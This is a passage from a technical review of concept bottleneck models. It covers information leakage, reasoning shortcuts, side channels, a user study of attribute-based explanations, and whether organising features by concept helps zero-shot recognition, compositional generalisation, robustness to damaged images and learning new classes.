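Leakage is information that a named unit carries beyond what its name describes. For example, crows and ravens both have black plumage, so the true value of that attribute is 1 for both and can't distinguish them. Suppose the first stage gives every crow 0.6 for black plumage and every raven 0.9. Checking the attribute with a threshold of 0.5 finds no errors. But the second stage can compute 10 × (score − 0.75), which is −1.5 for crows and 1.5 for ravens. The sigmoid function converts these to probabilities of 18% and 82% for "raven". The model then classifies every bird correctly by using a difference in scores that has nothing to do with whether the bird has black plumage.

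A person who saw the 0.6 would probably read it as slight doubt about the bird's colour. If they corrected it to 1, the second stage would compute 2.5 and output "raven" with 92% probability, even for a crow. Correcting every bird this way would lower accuracy from 100% to 50% if the two species were equally common.

Joint training can favour this arrangement. If both species scored 0.99, the attribute loss would be only 0.01, but the second stage could only guess between them, for an answer loss of 0.69. Scores of 0.6 for one species and 0.9 for the other raise the attribute loss to 0.31 but cut the answer loss to 0.20. This lowers the total loss whenever λ, the weight on the attribute loss, is below about 1.65. Raising λ doesn't remove the incentive, because the two scores can move closer together. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99, with a weight of 300 in the second stage, give the same answers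 and still lower the total loss until λ reaches almost 100.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the standard loss, which rewards a unit for predicting its attribute but does not penalise it for encoding anything else. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image and still achieve a low loss.

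### From early demonstrations to measurement

Concern about leakage grew in 2021. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* traced attribute predictions back to the input and found that they didn't correspond to anything meaningful in it. Joint training was one suspected cause, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also occurs without it. They trained a network to predict two attributes of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that included neither digit. They then froze this network and trained another to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. Both attributes were false for every image, so a network given their true values could do no better than guessing, with 50% accuracy, but the network given the scores reached 69%.

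Nothing in the first network's training required it to encode whether a digit is odd or even. But its score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, and this distance varies from digit to digit. Graded scores alone can therefore cause some leakage.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, defined a measure that compares a predicted attribute, ĉ, with its true value, c:

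$$\text{leakage} = \max\left(0, \; \frac{I(\hat{c};y) - I(c;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here y is the answer, and I and H stand for information and uncertainty, as in the measure of binding. In the crow and raven example, H(y) is 1 bit. The scores contain 1 bit of information about the species and the true attribute contains none, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A companion measure compares how much information pairs of attributes give about each other.

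Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two bottleneck models that both predicted the attributes and answers almost perfectly on artificial pictures of 3D shapes. When they replaced every predicted attribute with its true value, one model was unaffected, but the other's accuracy fell to 67 percentage points below what true attributes allow. Across eight test settings, the correlation between their measure of leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure.

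These figures still depend on how researchers estimate the information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposed a related measure and found that its stability depends on the choice of classifier, much as figures for binding depend on the probe.

Parisini and colleagues also looked for causes of leakage. Removing attributes needed for the answer increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Training harder on the attributes reduced it, but never to zero.

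Researchers disagree about whether all leakage is bad. *Foundations of Interpretable Models (2025)* argues that extra information about the answer can be useful if it is well controlled, but that extra information about other attributes is always undesirable. Parisini and colleagues suggest that information about other attributes may help a model recover when it gets an attribute wrong. Both views can be right, because a unit that also carries information about another unit's attribute may improve accuracy while becoming harder to interpret.

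### Keeping extra information out

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage. Crows and ravens then both have a 1 for black plumage, so the score no longer carries a hidden code. Parisini and colleagues treat rounded bottlenecks trained in two independent stages as free of leakage by definition, and their leakage measure was close to zero for such models.

Mahinpei and colleagues were less confident. They found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no attributes, defined by random boundaries, can together reveal a lot about an image. This is compatible with the position of Parisini and colleagues, who count only the information that predictions add to the attributes' true values, because those true values also reveal a lot about the image. Even when rounding stops a unit from containing more information than its attribute, the attribute may still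 be irrelevant.

Almudévar and colleagues keep graded values and add a penalty instead. The penalty for a unit with value z is

$$(z - t)^2$$

where the target t is 3 if the attribute is present and −3 if it is absent. Crows and ravens have the same target for black plumage, so any difference between them adds to the loss. Training also adds random noise to each unit, which would drown out a tiny gap like the one between 0.98 and 0.99. They report units that are easier to interpret and correct than those of existing alternatives.

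*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models (2026)* tests directly for leakage by giving each training image the complete attribute list of another image, chosen at random, and retraining the model. The lists remain realistic but no longer contain information about the image or the answer, so high accuracy after retraining would be a sign of leakage. The paper's own design, which learns how attributes depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one. A bottleneck that takes its attributes from a vision-language model leaked strongly.

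None of these remedies can supply information that the attributes lack. If black plumage is the only attribute, a model without leakage can't distinguish a crow from a raven. Parisini and colleagues therefore advise training classifiers on the true attributes before building a bottleneck. If even complex classifiers do badly, the task doesn't suit a bottleneck.

The result of this check can depend on the labels. On the standard bird photographs, Parisini and colleagues reached 100% accuracy from the true attributes using species-wide labels, while Saralajew and colleagues got far lower accuracy using labels for individual photographs. The second premise is realistic when the attributes determine the answer and training or rounding removes the surplus. In the bird photographs, the attributes seem to determine the answer only if the labels describe the species rather than the bird in the picture.

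### Right answers from wrong attributes

A unit with leakage still predicts its own attribute, but a unit can also represent the wrong thing while the model's answers stay right, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, mention driving models that confuse pedestrians with red lights. Both mean that the car must stop, so the mistake doesn't affect the answer until the difference matters.

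The main example is deciding whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The model should read the digits and add them, but it could instead read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. For 3 and 8, it then adds 1 and 0 and correctly answers "odd". This works for every pair, so training on the answers can't rule it out. With only the digits 0 to 4, there are 64 such shortcuts if the model already has the rule for combining the digits, and about 100,000 if it must also learn the rule.

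Whether answers alone can teach a model the right attributes depends on the task. One model that was given the rule scored 0.99 for its answers but only 0.43 for the digits, where 1 is perfect. A bottleneck that had to learn the rule scored 0.90 for answers and 0.09 for digits. In theory, the answers are enough to identify the digits when the task is to predict the sum itself, because a sum of 0 requires two zeros, a sum of 1 then identifies the digit 1, and so on. On that task, the same bottleneck scored 0.98 for answers and 0.99 for digits.

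These models had no labels for the digits, whereas an ordinary bottleneck has attribute labels. Such labels prevent most shortcuts in the units, but the second stage can still learn a rule that fails on new combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this by training a bottleneck without any pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one. With labels for all the digits, it scored 0.97 on familiar kinds of pairs but only 0.40 on the missing kind. The lower score rose to 0.97 only when they also trained the second stage directly on true digits and their answers.

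Attribute labels from a vision-language model can also be wrong. Debole and colleagues compared such labels with those included in three datasets. The table gives precision, the share of the model's labels that were right, followed by recall, the share of the true labels that the model found.

| Source of labels | Artificial shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
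| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

Here too, a bottleneck can give good answers even when its attributes are bad. On the artificial shapes, the task was to say whether a picture contained a red pill. One bottleneck trained on CLIP's similarity scores achieved 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a bottleneck with expert labels. But its attribute quality score was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the bottleneck with expert labels.

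Debole and colleagues suggest that the artificial pictures were too unlike the models' training data, since the models surely know common colours and shapes. They used fairly small models, and newer ones may do much better. The near match for birds shows that automatic labels can work, but the large differences between datasets mean that developers should check a sample of the labels against expert ones each time.

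### Following the answer back to the units

The third premise concerns the second stage. If that stage is a weighted sum of six attributes, a person can redo the calculation by hand, as in the earlier crow and raven prediction. With hundreds of attributes, doing so is hardly practical, even though the formula is just as simple.

A simple second stage can also make leakage worse. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when the answer depended on the attributes in a way that a weighted sum can't compute. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two attributes is present, and the second stage answers "yes" when their scores add up to more than 1.25. Joint training could produce these scores:

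| Attributes present | Scores | Sum | Answer | Sum of true values | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | no | 0 | no |
| One | 0.99, 0.49 | 1.48 | yes | 1 | no |
| Both | 0.51, 0.51 | 1.02 | no | 2 | yes |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5 and every answer is right. But the rule that a person would read from the second stage, "yes if both are present", is wrong, and the model follows it only after someone enters the true values. A more flexible second stage would make this trick unnecessary but would be harder for people to follow. When the true rule is complicated, developers may therefore have to choose between the second and third premises.

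#### Side channels

The unnamed numbers that some developers add to a bottleneck form a side channel, which lets information reach the answer without passing through the named units. The second stage then computes

$$\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$$

where ĉ contains the named attributes and ψ(x) the unnamed numbers. One might hope that a side channel would at least keep the named units clean by absorbing whatever is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this by leaving one of three independent attributes out of the list and adding one unnamed unit. The unit didn't consistently learn the missing attribute, and sometimes contained information about the other two.

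Leakage measures can miss a side channel. *Measuring What Matters (2026)* applied Parisini and colleagues' leakage measure to four designs. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, while a design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM scored low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its attributes.

Concept embedding models give each attribute a vector, and these vectors can serve the same purpose as a separate side channel, which the models lack. Parisini and colleagues note that on the bird photographs, these models remain about as accurate with up to 90% of the attributes removed. Most of the named attributes are therefore unnecessary for accuracy.

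*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) offers the strongest defence of such models. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that attribute lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without any leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. He calls leakage benign if both the extra information covers what the attributes lack and the information about each attribute sits in the part of the representation that a correction changes. A correction can then change the attribute without destroying the rest of the information.

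To encourage this, he added a term to the loss that measures the error in the answer when true values replace all the predicted attributes. He tested it on the birds with 22 named attributes and 500 unnamed units. The model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck with the same attributes and no side channel. It predicted the attributes about as well as that bottleneck did, and correcting them improved its answers. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched those of the bottleneck without a side channel, compared with 2.0 when the extra term was left out.

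This is good evidence that a side channel doesn't have to make corrections useless. It is weaker evidence that a person can follow the answer, because the five largest weights may not account for most of it. If five attributes each added 2 to a score and 500 unnamed units each added 0.1, the attributes would contribute 10 and the unnamed units 50. Successful corrections don't prove that a person can follow the answer either, since Espinosa Zarlenga used the same term to make an ordinary network with no bottleneck and no loss on the attributes respond to corrections.

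He also argues that if the list of attributes is incomplete, it can't fully explain a bottleneck's predictions, even without leakage. This seems right about why a bird is a raven, but not about why the model answered "raven". If the answer depends only on the listed attributes, they explain it completely, even when it is wrong.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using attributes such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the score for grade includes hidden signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may erase them. Espinosa Zarlenga's approach could prevent this by keeping the extra information separate, but the doctor still couldn't see that the recommendation depended on that information or check whether the information was right.

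The third premise therefore holds fully only when the list of attributes is short, the second stage is simple and suits the task, and there is no side channel. A well-trained model with a side channel offers a partial explanation, which may be enough for correcting mistakes but isn't enough for ruling out that the model used a particular piece of information.

### Do people make better decisions?

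Bogani and colleagues tested the fourth premise in two experiments with 705 participants after exclusions. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items and received no feedback. The model was right on eight of the ten. Its six attributes included "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows.

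Participants saw one of four versions. The table shows how often their final judgements were right.

| What participants saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its attributes | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and attributes they could change | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of support were significantly better than none for emails, but only the two that included attributes were significantly better for sparrows. The most important comparison for interpretability is between seeing the attributes and seeing the answer alone, and those differences were between 2 and 4 points, none of them statistically significant. The experiments can't rule out a small benefit from seeing the attributes, but they found no clear one for the average participant.

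Narrower comparisons showed signs of a benefit. An explanation should help most when the model is wrong. When it was wrong about an email, people who saw fixed attributes were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. The sparrow experiment showed no significant difference of this kind.

Participants generally used the attributes as intended. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong attributes and only 5% of the correct ones. They were right on 88% of the photographs for which they changed something and 79% of the others. With emails, they changed 22% of the wrong attributes and 9% of the correct ones, and accuracy was about the same whether or not they changed anything. This pattern fits Bogani and colleagues' view that attributes help more when the task is unfamiliar and the attributes are easy to see. But the two tasks differed in many other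 ways, so the experiments don't isolate the cause.

About a third of the people who could change attributes never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, a barely significant improvement on the 79% for the answer alone (p = 0.049). The people who chose to change attributes may have been more attentive. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, so attentiveness is unlikely to explain the whole gain. That is reasonable, but only an experiment that assigned people to change attributes could settle it.

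Bogani and colleagues also excluded 209 of the 551 participants in the sparrow experiment, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those failures were in the group without support. The people who remained in that group could have been unusually attentive, which would make support look less useful than it is. The researchers also stopped assigning people entirely at random after the first 400, but the results were the same for those 400 alone.

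Seeing attributes didn't make people trust the model more. People who changed attributes rated the model slightly lower on whether it could outperform a novice than people who saw only its answer did. That may be a reasonable response to seeing its mistakes.

Earlier experiments provide little evidence against these results. Bogani and colleagues describe one in which Furby and colleagues had people play blackjack with help from a bottleneck model. It found some benefit from changing attributes, but had only 13 people per group. Another experiment, with dermatology experts, had no group that saw only the model's answer, so it couldn't show what the attributes added.

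Bogani and colleagues tested the attributes under favourable conditions. They used only six, and all six were clearly visible in the sparrow photographs. A bottleneck with a hundred attributes, some of them wrong or hidden from view, would probably help less. A developer might also use named units to find a fault that affects thousands of predictions, as when Kazmierczak and colleagues improved a bird classifier by deleting its background attributes. The experiments with emails and sparrows didn't test that use, since their participants were members of the public judging single items.

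## Does organising features by concept help transfer?

The other benefit Chang claimed is transfer. He assumed that conceptual understanding transfers but that features, like memorised facts, do not. He also took from the theory of teaching a distinction between "low-road" transfer, to tasks much like those already learned, and "high-road" transfer, to dissimilar tasks, which requires highly general concepts.

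Features can transfer without being organised by concept. DINOv2's frozen features worked for photographs, videos and pixel labelling, although nobody had grouped them by concept. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, also fitted linear probes to one frozen CLIP encoder. One probe sorted ImageNet pictures into a thousand classes with 79.7% accuracy, and another distinguished 200 bird species with 81.4% accuracy.

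The premise is easier to defend when examples are missing. Both of those probes were trained on labelled pictures of every class they had to recognise. Organising features might still help when a class has no pictures, familiar properties appear in a new combination, the training set is small, or the images are damaged. Testing this requires a comparison with similar features left ungrouped, which many studies lack.

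### Recognising an animal from its description

Named attributes can do something that an ordinary probe cannot, which is to recognise a class without any training pictures of it. Researchers call this zero-shot recognition. In 2009 Christoph Lampert and two colleagues proposed a method for it named direct attribute prediction. People first write a table of the attributes of every class, including the classes without pictures. Attribute classifiers then learn from the classes that do have pictures, and the system chooses the unseen class whose row in the table fits a new picture best:

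$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c} \prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(a_m^c \mid x)}{p(a_m^c)}$$

In *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), *a* is class *c*'s value for attribute *m* in the table, such as "striped" or "not striped". The numerator is the classifier's probability that picture *x* has this value, and the denominator is how common the value is among the training classes.

Suppose the unseen classes are zebra (striped, hooved), moose (not striped, hooved) and seal (neither). A fifth of the training classes have stripes and half have hooves. For a photograph of a zebra, the classifiers give 0.4 for stripes and 0.9 for hooves. The scores are

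- zebra: (0.4 / 0.2) × (0.9 / 0.5) = 3.6
- moose: (0.6 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.5) = 1.35
- seal: (0.6 / 0.8) × (0.1 / 0.5) = 0.15

The system answers "zebra" even though it gives stripes a probability of only 0.4, because that is high for such a rare attribute. Without the denominators, moose would have won, with a score of 0.54 to zebra's 0.36.

Multiplying the terms makes the method fragile. If tall grass hides the zebra's legs and the probability of hooves drops to 0.05, the score for zebra falls to 0.2 and the score for seal rises to about 1.4. A real table has many more attributes, and so many more chances for such an error. Describing each unseen class is also slow and often needs an expert, as Al-Halah, Tapaswi and Stiefelhagen (2016) noted in *Recovering the Missing Link*. They predicted the table's entries from the class's name instead.

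Animals with Attributes, a standard test, uses 40 kinds of animal for training and 10 others for testing (*Attributes2Classname*, 2017). Results on such tests were modest for years. *Zero Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (2014) described recognising new classes from their attributes as still at the "proof of concept" stage, because attribute predictions were too unreliable. By 2017, *Zero-Shot Learning* included direct attribute prediction mainly for its historical importance, since methods that scored how well a whole image vector fitted a whole class description had overtaken it.

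Today CLIP does the same job from the class names alone. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 55.4% on the birds. CLIP's task is easier in one respect, since its training pictures must have included many of these classes, whereas Lampert's method had to recognise animals absent from its own. Still, the most widely used form of zero-shot recognition now relies on bottom-up features and language, without a list of attributes.

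Other researchers kept the named attributes but also trained on some pictures of the new classes. In *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning* (2021), Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee trained a network on six kinds of animal and tied each unit in one layer to a phrase such as "furry torso". They then froze that layer and trained only the final layer on deer, rabbits, polar bears, otters and foxes. Accuracy was 96%, but the units that contributed to the answers included "beak" for polar bears and "feathery tail" for deer and otters. A polar bear's muzzle can look like a beak from some angles, so the feature was useful for the new class although its name was wrong. Wickramanayake and colleagues didn't repeat the transfer test with an ordinary frozen layer, so the result doesn't show whether naming the units helped.

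### Familiar properties in new combinations

Kapl and colleagues compared organised and unorganised versions of the same features. They tested whether grouping features by object helps a system answer questions about objects that combine familiar properties in new ways.

The experiments used three computer-drawn worlds. CLEVRTex has 192 kinds of object, which combine eight shapes (such as teapot and cone), three sizes and eight materials (such as red leather). Super-CLEVR has 2,688 kinds of vehicle, which differ in shape, size, material, colour and texture. MOVi-C has 36 household items in three sizes, or 108 kinds. In each world, a fifth of the kinds appeared only in the test. The "easy", "medium" and "hard" training sets drew on 80%, 40% and 20% of all kinds. For Super-CLEVR the shares were 10%, 5% and 1%, because larger shares had made the test too easy. Every training set had 40,000 pictures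 of three to six objects, with about 42 questions per picture.

The unorganised representation was DINOv2's 256 patch vectors. The organised one was seven slots from a version of DINOSAUR trained on those patch vectors. A transformer with two or five layers then answered the questions from one of these representations. For comparison, another transformer received a perfect list of the properties of each visible object.

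The table gives accuracy on the new combinations, in per cent, and the change in percentage points when slots replaced patches.

| World and training set | Patches, small model | Change with slots | Patches, large model | Change with slots | True properties, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5 | +7.0 | 85.4 | −2.9 | 99.2 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8 | +12.3 | 70.3 | +3.0 | 97.5 |
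| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0 | +5.6 | 55.4 | +0.1 | 76.2 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9 | −0.3 | 68.1 | −3.5 | 93.3 |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 57.0 | +1.6 | 63.0 | −2.2 | 91.6 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7 | +1.2 | 51.7 | +0.4 | 67.0 |
| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5 | +1.0 | 60.0 | −0.8 | 96.3 |
| MOVi-C, medium | 53.6 | +1.1 | 56.0 | −0.4 | 84.2 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4 | +1.6 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 |

With the small model, slots helped in eight of the nine cases, though by a large margin only on CLEVRTex. With the large model, patches did better on all three easy sets, and slots and patches were nearly equal on the hard ones. Replacing DINOv2 with SigLIP2, an encoder trained on images and text, gave a similar pattern. This may be because a larger model can learn which patches belong together, so it gains less from receiving them already grouped.

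Slots are also far more compact than patches, using 1,792 numbers per picture instead of 98,304, but compactness alone doesn't explain the gains. On the easy CLEVRTex set, slots added 7.0 points for the small model. Reducing the patches to seven vectors with an ordinary attention layer lost 1.2 points, and clustering them into seven groups by similarity lost 16.5.

The slots' compactness saves computation. On the easy Super-CLEVR set, the large model using patches needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the slots' best result, and three times as much to beat it by 3.5 points.

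Part of the slot layer's gain may come from its training, without labels, on pictures from the same artificial world, to which the DINOv2 encoder was not adapted. But using only seven slots probably lowered its scores. With eleven, the large model reached 85.7% on the easy CLEVRTex set, about level with patches, and 74.3% on the medium one, four points above patches.

The last column of the table matters most for Chang's argument because it shows that even perfect organisation is not enough to secure generalisation. It uses the objects' true properties, which are better organised than any learned representation, since each attribute is correct and belongs to a definite object. With these properties, and after training on the hard CLEVRTex set, the large model answered 99.6% of questions correctly on familiar combinations. On new combinations, its accuracy fell to 76.2% and the small model's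 to 70.2%.

The remaining errors must come from what the question-answering model learned. The hard CLEVRTex set contains only about 38 kinds of object, so at least 26 of the 64 possible pairs of shape and material never occur in training. If every teapot in the training pictures is made of leather or denim, the model can answer the training questions correctly with rules that work only for leather and denim teapots, even if it is given a list of each object's properties.

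The learned representations also scored far below the true properties on the hard sets. A model given only the questions, without any picture, got 41% to 48% right. With the large model, both patches and slots scored only 6 to 14 points higher than that.

### More pictures or more kinds of picture

Kapl and colleagues varied the number of training pictures from 1,024 to 40,000 and found that variety mattered more than quantity. Nearly all models did at least as well with about 16,000 pictures from the easy set as with all 40,000 from the medium set, which has half as many kinds of object. Slots helped most when pictures were scarce. On the easy MOVi-C set, the large model did better with patches than with slots only when it had all 40,000 pictures.

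Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the amount of training data from its variety more sharply. They trained networks from scratch to recognise two of an object's properties, such as colour and shape, and controlled how many combinations appeared in training. In one experiment, each property had three values and each value appeared in only one combination, so the training pictures might show only red squares, blue circles and green triangles. Even with four times as many pictures of these combinations, accuracy was still 60 to 80 points lower on the other combinations than on the familiar ones. This is unsurprising because a network can identify the shape in every training picture from the colour alone, and more pictures of the same combinations don't contradict that rule.

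When at least three quarters of all combinations appeared in training, accuracy on the remaining combinations exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. But training data from the web leaves many combinations out. LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple" and "tiny seat".

Uselis and colleagues also examined how the networks' vectors changed as training covered more combinations of properties. When training covered under a tenth of the combinations, probes could not reliably read the properties from the vectors. When it covered between a quarter and three quarters, probes trained on every combination read the properties perfectly, but the networks were only 60% to 80% accurate on new combinations. The vector for an object came close to a sum of one part for its colour and one for its shape only when training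 covered a larger share of the combinations.

Such sums make generalisation cheap. Suppose a red square has the vector (3, 1), a blue square (1, 1) and a blue circle (1, 4). If the vectors are sums, the vector for a red circle must be

$$(3, 1) + (1, 4) - (1, 1) = (3, 4)$$

so three combinations determine the fourth. Uselis and colleagues proved that with perfect sums, and parts that are sufficiently independent of one another, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly. In this sense a bottom-up representation can have a useful organisation without anyone labelling its features.

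*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) examines whether this structure is necessary as well as useful. It considers linear probes trained in the standard way on properties with two values each. The probes must be right on every combination, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. The paper proves that the vectors must then be sums of one part per property, and that changes in different properties must be at right angles. In the example above, going from red to blue adds (−2, 0) and going from square to circle adds (0, 3), which are at right angles.

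Existing encoders partly meet these conditions. For CLIP, SigLIP and the DINO family, sums of parts accounted for 40% to 60% of the relevant variation between vectors, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Encoders with a higher share also did better on unseen combinations, though a third factor, such as better training data, could explain this correlation. The theorem also requires identical probabilities from every permitted training set, and real systems could generalise well without that.

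The theory describes each picture by a single set of values. As Uselis and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves out which attribute belongs to which object, and a plain sum can't record that. Additive features therefore seem well suited to describing one object, but a scene with several objects also needs some way to keep each object's features separate, such as slots.

### Bottlenecks on damaged pictures

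Concept bottleneck models have a different potential advantage, which is that they rely on the link between an animal's attributes and its species. That link stays the same when light and background change how the animal looks in a photograph. Koh and colleagues found some support for this when their bottleneck models made fewer mistakes than an ordinary network on birds against unfamiliar backgrounds.

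The result is the opposite on damaged pictures. Zhang and colleagues attached three kinds of bottleneck to the same frozen CLIP encoder and tested them on ten kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and missing pixels. DCBM takes its concepts from clusters of image fragments, while the label-free and post-hoc models start from written names. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean pictures and on moderately damaged ones, averaged over the ten kinds of damage.

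| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, damaged | Birds, clean | Birds, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 69.8 | 45.1 | 75.8 | 35.1 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 75.5 | 53.2 | 75.1 | 39.7 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 72.0 | 49.7 | 77.7 | 50.8 |
| CLIP with class names only | 68.3 | 50.7 | 55.4 | 41.0 |
| Linear probe, no bottleneck | 79.7 | 56.7 | 81.4 | 59.1 |

The linear probe did best in every column. It uses the same image vectors as the bottlenecks, so comparing the two is close to a direct test of the concept layer's effect. Here, the layer lowered accuracy on both clean and damaged pictures.

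Part of the trouble arises in the concept layer. Under the most severe damage, an image's CLIP vector still pointed in broadly the same direction as before, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.72, but the highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet pictures, depending on the model. In one example, missing pixels lowered the score of a cockatoo's top concept in DCBM from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The model divides scores by their usual spread, which was only 0.00003 for this concept, so the standardised score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the answer changed to "American egret". The model still explained its answer in terms of concepts, so a user would have had no warning.

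Some concepts were much more stable than others. Zhang and colleagues removed the least stable ones and retrained the final layer, which raised accuracy on damaged pictures by about 1 point on ImageNet and by 2 to 10 points on the birds. All three models were still less accurate than the linear probe.

These results are compatible with those of Koh and colleagues because new backgrounds break an accidental link between a species and its surroundings but leave the bird's attributes visible, whereas noise and blur obscure the attributes themselves. To address this weakness, *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) proposes adjusting a bottleneck after deployment with unlabelled pictures from the new conditions.

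#### Corrections under noise

Unlike a probe, a bottleneck lets a person correct an attribute. For example, a doctor may still be able to read a noisy X-ray that confuses the model, and so correct the attributes it got wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that whether such corrections work on noisy images depends on leakage.

In a plain bottleneck, a correction replaces the predicted value with a constant such as 1. Once every attribute is corrected, the second stage receives the same numbers for a noisy picture as for a clean one, so accuracy is the same. In a concept embedding model, a correction only selects one of two vectors computed from the picture, and noise has already distorted both. Even with every attribute corrected, accuracy stayed well below that on clean pictures. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

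Their remedy, MixCEM, builds each vector from a fixed part, c̄, which is the same for all pictures, and a part r(x) that depends on the picture:

$$c = \bar{c} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p})\big)\, r(x)$$

Here H is the uncertainty, in bits, of the predicted probability that the attribute is present. If the probability is 0.99, H is about 0.08 and the vector keeps 92% of the picture-dependent part. If it is 0.5, H is 1 and only the fixed part remains. Noise tends to make predictions less certain, which raises H and reduces the noise's effect on the vector.

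On clean bird photographs with only a quarter of the usual attributes, MixCEM and the concept embedding model both reached about 74% accuracy, compared with 56% for a plain bottleneck. With noise in 5% of the pixels and no corrections, MixCEM scored only 29.7% and the concept embedding model 24.1%. Corrections helped more, and after them MixCEM was up to 48 points more accurate on noisy animal pictures. However, corrections require a person who can still see the attributes, and when the list of attributes was incomplete, they did not always restore the accuracy reached on clean pictures.

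### New classes without forgetting old ones

To add new classes over time, Chang relied on iCaRL, which stores pictures. More recent systems, such as *CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026), combine a bottleneck with methods that store no pictures.

1. A language model suggests attributes for the new classes, and the system discards any that nearly duplicate existing ones.
2. The attribute layer trains on the new pictures, with a penalty for changing its outputs for old attributes.
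3. For each old class, the system finds the most similar new class and shifts that class's feature vectors so that their average matches the stored average of the old class.
4. The final layer trains on the real vectors of the new classes and the shifted ones that stand in for the old classes.

Suppose the average goose has the vector (4, 1) and the stored average for ducks is (3, 2). A goose picture with the vector (5, 1) becomes a substitute duck at (5, 1) − (4, 1) + (3, 2) = (4, 2). The substitutes vary around the duck average as geese vary around theirs, but real ducks may vary differently.

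Javadi and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 36% over earlier interpretable systems on seven datasets, and accuracy comparable to that of systems without named attributes. The second comparison, which is the relevant one for transfer, suggests that systems can use named attributes with little loss of accuracy, but it is not evidence that the names themselves reduce forgetting.

The method of Ji and colleagues, which keeps a table of averages from which it can fit attributes named later, had the highest accuracy among interpretable methods in all 16 of their test settings, with a relative gain of 18.1% over CI-CBM. It also uses the stored averages to work out how much a new attribute should count for old classes. For example, "webbed feet" should help to separate ducks from sparrows but not from geese. If the predictor gives ducks slightly lower "webbed feet" scores than it gives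 geese, the final layer could use this error to tell them apart, so the method penalises such differences.

However, the frozen encoder and the stored averages provide the protection against forgetting. Ji and colleagues list two earlier methods that use no named attributes and also recover exactly the classifier they would have fitted to all past pictures. Named attributes add the ability to apply a new description to old classes.

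## Where the concepts come from: a given vocabulary or discovery

Developers can fix a list of concepts first and train the network to match it, or train the network first and then search for concepts in what it has learned. People know the words in a given list, but the list may leave out something the task needs. A search starts from what the network represents, but people may not recognise the results, and another search might find different ones.

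### Experts, databases and language models

Koh and colleagues used attributes that doctors already rely on to grade arthritis. Such lists are dependable but take a lot of work, because someone also has to label the training images. Using a database takes less work. Chang planned to take his concept names from Microsoft's concept graph, and *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) used ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "a car has wheels". Many recent systems use a language model to list what distinguishes the classes.

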